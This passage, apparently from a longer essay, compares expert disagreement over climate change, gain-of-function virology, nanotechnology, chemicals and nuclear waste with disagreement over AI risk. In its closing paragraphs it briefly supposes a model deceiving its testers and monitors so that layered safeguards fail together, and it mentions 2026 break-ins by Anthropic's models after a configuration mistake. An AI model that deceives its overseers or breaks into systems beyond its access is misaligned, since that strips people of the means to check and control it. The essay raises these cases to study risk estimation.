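The wording also made agreement look lower than it was. Evidence of human influence is much stronger for the past 50 years than for the past 150, and six people wrote in to say they would have answered differently about the shorter period. When Stenhouse and colleagues counted everyone who thought humans had contributed at all, the share rose to 93 percent among climate scientists who published mostly on climate and 59 percent among meteorologists who published nothing.

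The strongest predictor of a member's views was perceived consensus, meaning the share of climate scientists who the member thought accepted human-caused warming. Political ideology came second or tied for first, with liberals more convinced than conservatives. Members with more expertise were also more convinced, but expertise was a weaker predictor. Those who saw conflict over the issue within the society tended to be less convinced. Together with demographics, these factors explained 37 percent of the variation in how certain members were that warming was happening.

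Stenhouse and colleagues suggest that scientists may be taking social cues from their peers instead of weighing the evidence themselves. The survey can't confirm this, because people who accept human-caused warming may assume that others do too. Relying on a consensus can also be sensible. A weather forecaster too busy to read the climate literature has good reason to trust the scientists who wrote it, as long as they reached their conclusions fairly independently of one another.

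AI researchers may be following similar cues, especially at frontier labs, where colleagues often discuss the risks. Asking AI researchers for both their own views and their estimates of their colleagues' views could show whether perceived consensus matters as much in their field.

### Engineers in Alberta's oil industry

The economic geologists' low figure suggests that livelihood may influence people's views. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer examined this in *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), using survey responses from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the center of Canada's petroleum industry. Almost all agreed that the climate was changing. Lefsrud and Meyer sorted the respondents' explanations into five outlooks.

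| Outlook | Share | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with Kyoto | 36% | Humans are the main cause, and governments should regulate emissions |
| Nature is overwhelming | 24% | Climate change is part of the Earth's natural cycles |
| Fatalists | 17% | The causes are mixed, and action would achieve little |
| Economic responsibility | 10% | Regulation would do more harm to the economy than good |
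| Regulation activists | 5% | The causes are mixed or unclear, but regulation is worthwhile |

The remaining 8 percent didn't fit any of these groups. Resistance to regulation was more common among people in senior oil and gas positions, as the incentive explanation predicts. But the province's economy depends on oil, and the largest group still accepted that humans were the main cause of climate change, so incentives evidently affect opinion there without determining it.

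The influence of professional identity is harder to separate from that of money. Many skeptics presented themselves as the true experts and dismissed climate science as politics or bad modeling. A geologist who has spent a career studying ice ages that came and went without human influence has a basis for comparison that makes the present warming look ordinary, with or without an oil company salary. Selection may also contribute, since people who think oil is ruining the climate have less reason to join the oil industry.

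The respondents chose to take part, and all came from one province's professional association. The study therefore can't show that most scientists reject human-caused warming, but bloggers and columnists cited it as proof that they do.

The Alberta pattern is almost the reverse of what Samuel Marks reports about AI companies, where concern tends to rise with seniority. Senior staff in both industries have a financial interest in their product, but alarm about AI may help to advertise it, while alarm about climate change does not help to sell oil.

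### Modelers who trust their models

Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) tested whether the people who make a technology are the best judges of its flaws, as the certainty trough implies. Lahsen observed and interviewed scientists who build general circulation models, computer programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans, along with the atmospheric scientists who work with them.

One difficulty was telling the makers of climate models from their users. Teams in different places build different parts of a model, so a scientist who writes the code for clouds is also a user of another team's ocean code. Many modelers also use the finished model for their own research.

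Lahsen also found that modelers could trust their own models too much. Modelers spend years improving a simulation and their careers depend on it, and some grew so attached that they began to treat the results as if they were observations. Atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with real measurements were sometimes better at spotting where a model went wrong.

This could explain why the frontier lab staff whom Severin Field interviewed were more confident about automating AI research than the trough predicts. Lab researchers may become attached to a method after watching it succeed for years, and those who train models also depend on tests and tools that other teams built. Lahsen's argument weakens the claim that these researchers must be right because they are closest to the technology, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

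Nordhaus's survey allows another test of the trough because he asked for low and high estimates as well as a best guess. At 3°C of warming, the natural scientists' average estimates ran from a loss of 5.5 percent to a loss of 22 percent, a range of 16.5 points. The mainstream group's ran from a gain of 0.1 percent to a loss of 4.4 percent, a range of 4.5 points. The mainstream group was more certain by that measure but less certain relative to its best guess, since its range was three times that guess, compared with 1.3 times for the natural scientists. Researchers who test the trough on AI risk will also have to choose between these measures, because a worried theorist's range could be much wider than a calm engineer's in percentage points but narrower in proportion to the best guess.

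### Where the comparison with AI fails

The climate studies make it more plausible that similar influences affect AI experts, but they are much weaker evidence about which AI experts are right.

Selection probably affects both who becomes a climate scientist and who becomes an AI safety researcher. But outsiders can check climate scientists' claims against a long temperature record and well-tested physics, so the scientists' authority doesn't depend on why they entered the field. Safety researchers can test present models, but they have no record of superintelligent systems against which to check their forecasts. This makes it an imperfect analogy to compare safety researchers to climate scientists and other engineers to weather forecasters.

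Skeptical engineers lack such a record too, so they can't claim the climate scientists' role. Climate research also has a recognizable community of experts, whom Pindyck could find by searching for highly cited papers. Anyone who searched for experts on AI catastrophe in a similar way would have to decide whether to count philosophers, forecasters, or engineers who have never written about it.

The dispute about AI risk is more like the question of what 6°C of warming would cost than the question of whether humans are causing the warming. No modern economy has experienced that much warming, so experts have to extrapolate, and they disagree widely even though they accept the same physics. More facts about present AI systems might therefore leave much of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved.

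Economists have had decades to revise their estimates as the planet gradually warmed. Roughgarden and Schneider noted that the world could find out whose estimates were right by "performing the experiment" of substantial climate change over the next century. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the equivalent experiment with AI would allow only one try.

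## Expert disagreement about biosecurity and other hazardous technologies

Climate scientists study a hazard that other people create. A virologist who makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it is more like an engineer who trains AI models, because the work itself could cause the harm. Disputes over such research, and over nanotechnology, chemicals and nuclear waste, are therefore a more direct test of whether scientists rate the risks of their own field lower than other people do.

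### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives organisms new properties. Much of it is harmless, but some aims to make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can prepare for strains that might arise naturally. In *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) trace the dispute over this research to 2011 experiments that enabled a bird flu virus to spread among mammals.

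In January 2012, the scientists responsible and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, while insisting that it was safe and important. They extended the pause, which lasted a year in total, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

The argument resumed in July 2014, after one US agency had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and another had discovered smallpox virus on its premises. The 18 founders of the Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring in American laboratories more than twice a week on average. They wanted scientists to curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Four founders, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, worked at schools of public health. Others included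 a Nobel laureate, a scholar from an institute of public law, and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security.

Two weeks later, a group of 36 scientists called Scientists for Science replied that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that the group included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the two researchers most closely associated with gain-of-function experiments. The group argued that running laboratories well protects the public better than limiting the types of experiment. It also thought risks and benefits were hard to weigh in advance, because the benefits are often unexpected.

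Hundreds of scientists eventually signed one statement or the other. Edelmann, Moody and Light matched 378 of them with 19,257 of their publications. Those who had published mainly on virology, immunology or, to a lesser degree, cellular biochemistry were more likely to sign the Scientists for Science statement, while those who had worked on public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV treatment or the social side of health care were more likely to sign the Cambridge statement.

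Scientists also tended to sign the same statement as their past co-authors. When Edelmann and colleagues accounted for both specialty and co-authorship, specialty still predicted support for the research, but opposition depended mostly on co-authorship. They suggest that supporters knew and trusted laboratory safety procedures, while opponents came from many fields and relied more on one another.

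That fits a proximity effect, in which familiarity makes a hazard seem manageable. But people who found such work intolerable may have avoided virology, and virologists had more to lose from new rules. Edelmann and colleagues point out that most signatories had no direct interest in the disputed experiments, so money alone is unlikely to explain their choices. They could still have worried that restrictions would spread to the rest of their field.

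Like public debates about AI, the two lists of signatories exaggerate the division, because scientists without strong opinions had little reason to sign either statement. The virologist Michael Imperiale signed both statements. He and a co-author, who had also signed the Cambridge statement, wrote in a comment included in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that they saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety, and had never supported a moratorium.

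### Two estimates from one accident record

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimate the rate of accidental laboratory infections. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported four such infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Laboratories that handled regulated pathogens accumulated 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year) in that period, so the rate was about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.

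Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied this rate by the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. In models of an easily transmissible flu virus, that chance is 5 to 60 percent. The result is a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing one.

They acknowledged that the estimate could be too high, since flu laboratories often take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among animals may not spread among people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other containment levels, but the count of four infections leaves out any that happened there.

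Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports but estimated the risk for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. The table breaks down the difference between his estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about |
| --- | --- |
| Counts only viral infections, of which there were none, and counts by worker instead of by laboratory | 14 |
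| Better containment, training and equipment | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Infected staff less contagious because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| A virus less contagious than pandemic flu | 2 |
| All seven together | 40 million |

Fouchier concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to someone else far less than once every 33 billion years.

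The first adjustment depends on which past accidents count. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected that an absence of accidents doesn't establish a very low rate. When an event has never happened in a given number of trials, the usual upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15 percent, barely below the 0.2 percent they had started with. They added that viral infections had occurred in laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that many infections go unreported.

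The two sides also disagreed about near misses. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, infectious material had left a high-containment laboratory because staff misjudged what it contained. Rozell explains in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that Fouchier considered such errors irrelevant because they had caused no infection, had not involved an engineered flu virus, or had happened in a different type of laboratory. Critics saw them as failures of the procedures his estimate relied on. This is the reference class problem again, since counting only cases that closely resemble Fouchier's laboratory leaves few accidents or none.

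Most of the 40 million comes from the other six adjustments. Fouchier multiplied them together, which is correct only if each safeguard still works when the others fail. But quarantine and post-exposure drugs both require someone to notice the exposure, so neither would help if the virus infected someone in another building who didn't know it was there. Rozell cites a study that estimated a 5 to 15 percent chance of an escape going undetected. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two safeguards together can reduce the risk at most tenfold. In Fouchier's calculation, they reduce it 500-fold.

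Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought Fouchier had counted some safeguards twice, since many of the workers used to calculate the original infection rate were already vaccinated. They estimated that contagiousness was reduced by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and called the factors for containment and quarantine arbitrary.

These objections rule out 33 billion years as a serious estimate, but they don't show that Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range is right for a laboratory like Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the laboratory's extra precautions deserve some credit and left impartial assessors to decide how much.

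The two sides also disagreed about who the assessors should be. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the result, which would exclude Fouchier, who disclosed research funding and a related patent. Scientists for Science wanted experts able to assess specific experiments and existing laboratories, which favors people who work in those laboratories.

Fouchier's public statements changed as well. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote his earlier description of the virus he made as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2011 the danger made his discovery sound important, but by 2015 it was a reason to stop the work. New data or second thoughts might also explain the change, so it only suggests that incentives affected what he said.

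A month before publishing his own estimate, Fouchier had told a symposium that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell partly sympathizes and doubts that any calculation could have settled the dispute, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions even from facts they agreed on. Both accepted, for example, that scientists could not yet predict from a virus's genes how dangerous it would be. Critics concluded that the experiments had little practical use, while supporters saw a reason to do more of them. The sides came closer to agreement when they discussed how to make the research safer, and Kawaoka agreed that alternative techniques could replace some of the disputed work.

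### Rules from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other types of virus more dangerous. Officials identified 18 projects that might be affected. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals under a new framework (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). Lipsitch thought ending the pause could lead to an accidental pandemic, according to the Harvard Chan School (2018). In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign off on approvals.

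COVID-19 made the dispute more political because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. Eurasia Review's *Virologists Call For Rational Discourse On Gain Of Function Research* reports that in early 2023 more than 150 experts called for a more rational discussion of virology. They argued that their field already had abundant oversight and that policymakers should avoid redundant rules.

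The Trump administration went much further. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that funding agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. A policy released in July 2026 applies to all pathogens, not only those that could cause a pandemic. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment and moves the review of proposals from funding agencies to an independent board. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal grants in the life sciences for five years.

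Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, said the policy was so uncertain in practice that it might be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare researchers away from infectious disease in general. The tuberculosis suspensions lend some support to the virologists' old fear that restrictions would expand, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. A scientist who opposes a restriction may therefore be worried about how officials will apply it rather than complacent about the danger.

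### Asilomar, where practitioners raised the alarm

The first famous dispute about altering organisms began with a warning from practitioners. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. Berg had planned such an experiment himself. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its likely danger.

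Working closely with a technology evidently doesn't always make people play down its risks. Recombinant DNA was so new that few outsiders understood it well enough to worry, which fits the version of the proximity effect in which the people developing a technology see its progress first. The biologists using it also had less to lose than the flu researchers of 2014, because hardly anyone had yet built a career or company on the technique.

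In 2014, the Cambridge Working Group proposed "a modern version of the Asilomar process". Scientists for Science answered that recombinant DNA research had been largely unregulated in 1975, whereas their own field already had extensive rules, as CIDRAP reports.

AI company employees also warned about their own field in the July 2026 statement, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, whereas Berg's group asked for an immediate pause that included their own experiments. Asilomar is also a reason not to assume that worried insiders are right. The disasters that biologists feared didn't happen, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years.

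### Nanotechnology, chemicals and nuclear waste

Researchers have measured scientists' views of risk more directly in three other fields.

Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied how scientists view the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. She interviewed "upstream" scientists, who develop the materials, and "downstream" scientists, who might later study the materials' effects on health, at a large American research university. In her study, published in 2007, most upstream scientists saw no new or substantial risks, while most downstream scientists worried about new, unforeseen and possibly substantial ones. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, none of the nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists, said they were particularly worried.

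Much of the disagreement was about whether nanomaterials were new. The developers had worked at this scale for years and were frustrated that the public and the media treated it as novel and therefore risky. They compared the materials with familiar chemistry, while the health scientists saw their effects as still unknown. This is good support for the reference class explanation, though the two groups also differed in training and in the information they saw. Interviews at a single university can't show how large or widespread the gap is.

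Nanotechnology scientists were more worried than the public about the technology's unknown effects on health and the environment, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*. The finding comes from 2007 surveys that used identically worded questions for 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers and 1,015 American adults. Whether scientists seem to underrate the risks of their own field therefore depends on whom they are compared with. Members of the public may have been less worried because they knew little about the subject.

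Surveys of toxicologists give clearer evidence about how experts' views differ by employer. Nancy Kraus (later Nancy Neil), Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and published the results in 1992. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic call this difference "affiliation bias". Their summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size.

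The industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues that animal tests in general can predict effects on people. But when a test was said to show that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to have less confidence that the result applied to people. Neither greater knowledge of chemicals nor a general distrust of animal tests easily explains that reversal. It fits the incentive explanation, which predicts that people examine unwelcome evidence more critically, though selection may also contribute.

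Later surveys found similar differences in Britain and Canada. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that British toxicologists in industry had more favorable attitudes toward chemicals than those in academic jobs. *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked Canadian toxicologists' judgments to their gender and general outlook as well as their employer. The American toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal tests can predict harm to people, which made it easier for such factors to influence their judgments.

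In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins‐Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists in industry gave less weight to technological risk than those at universities.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith report statistically significant differences between fields, but in a sample this large, even small differences can be significant. If the sample were split into two equal groups, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would reach significance. The result therefore shows that discipline probably made some difference, but not that the difference was large.

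Physicists and engineers work more closely with nuclear technology than biologists do, which could explain why they are less worried about it. But biologists study what radiation does to living things, while physicists study how to produce and contain it, so each group may think first of different past cases. Politics could also explain some of the difference. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argue that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues more generally that scientists' worldviews affect their judgments of risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

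### How far the cases carry over to AI

In most of these disputes, scientists who made or worked with a hazard, or whose employers sold it, were calmer than scientists who studied its effects. The engineers and safety researchers in Severin Field's survey fit this pattern. (The 2022 forecasting tournament seems to contradict it, since biological and nuclear specialists there tended to be more worried than generalists, but many of them worked on preventing catastrophes.)

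The frontier labs fit the pattern much less well. If employers influenced AI researchers as they seem to influence toxicologists, company staff should be the least worried group, but neither Grace's survey nor Field's interviews found that. Incentives may be part of the reason, since alarm can help advertise an AI model but not a chemical. Selection or better evidence could also explain the lab staff's concern, and we can't tell from the older disputes which explanation is right.

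None of the older studies isolates the effect of closeness to the technology. Powell's two groups worked at the same university, so different employers can't explain their disagreement, but they differed in both discipline and closeness. The toxicologists shared a discipline, but those in industry were paid by the manufacturers and were probably also closer to the products. Of the people who signed the 2014 statements, the virologists were closest to the experiments, but they also knew the most about them and had the most to lose from restrictions.

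These influences are easier to separate in AI, because engineers and safety researchers often have the same training and sometimes work for the same company. A difference in views between the pretraining staff and the safety staff at one lab could not easily come from discipline or employer, though it could still come from who chose or was hired for each team.

The gain-of-function dispute also suggests that a record of AI accidents may not bring risk estimates together. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had seven years of accident reports and still arrived at figures 40 million times apart. Estimates of AI risk could diverge for the same reasons. A lab might rely on tests before release, monitoring afterward and the ability to shut a model down. If each fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail one time in a million. But a model that can deceive its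 testers might also deceive its monitors. If half of the models that got past the tests also got past the other two safeguards, the combined failure rate would be one in 200.

People who assess AI also have to decide which incidents count as evidence of risk. An engineer could discount the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models because a configuration mistake made them possible, much as Fouchier discounted laboratory errors that infected nobody. A theorist could answer that the mistake and the models' response to it were the kind of failure that theorists worry about. Engineers and theorists would learn more from the next incident if they agreed beforehand on which kinds of incident would change their estimates.
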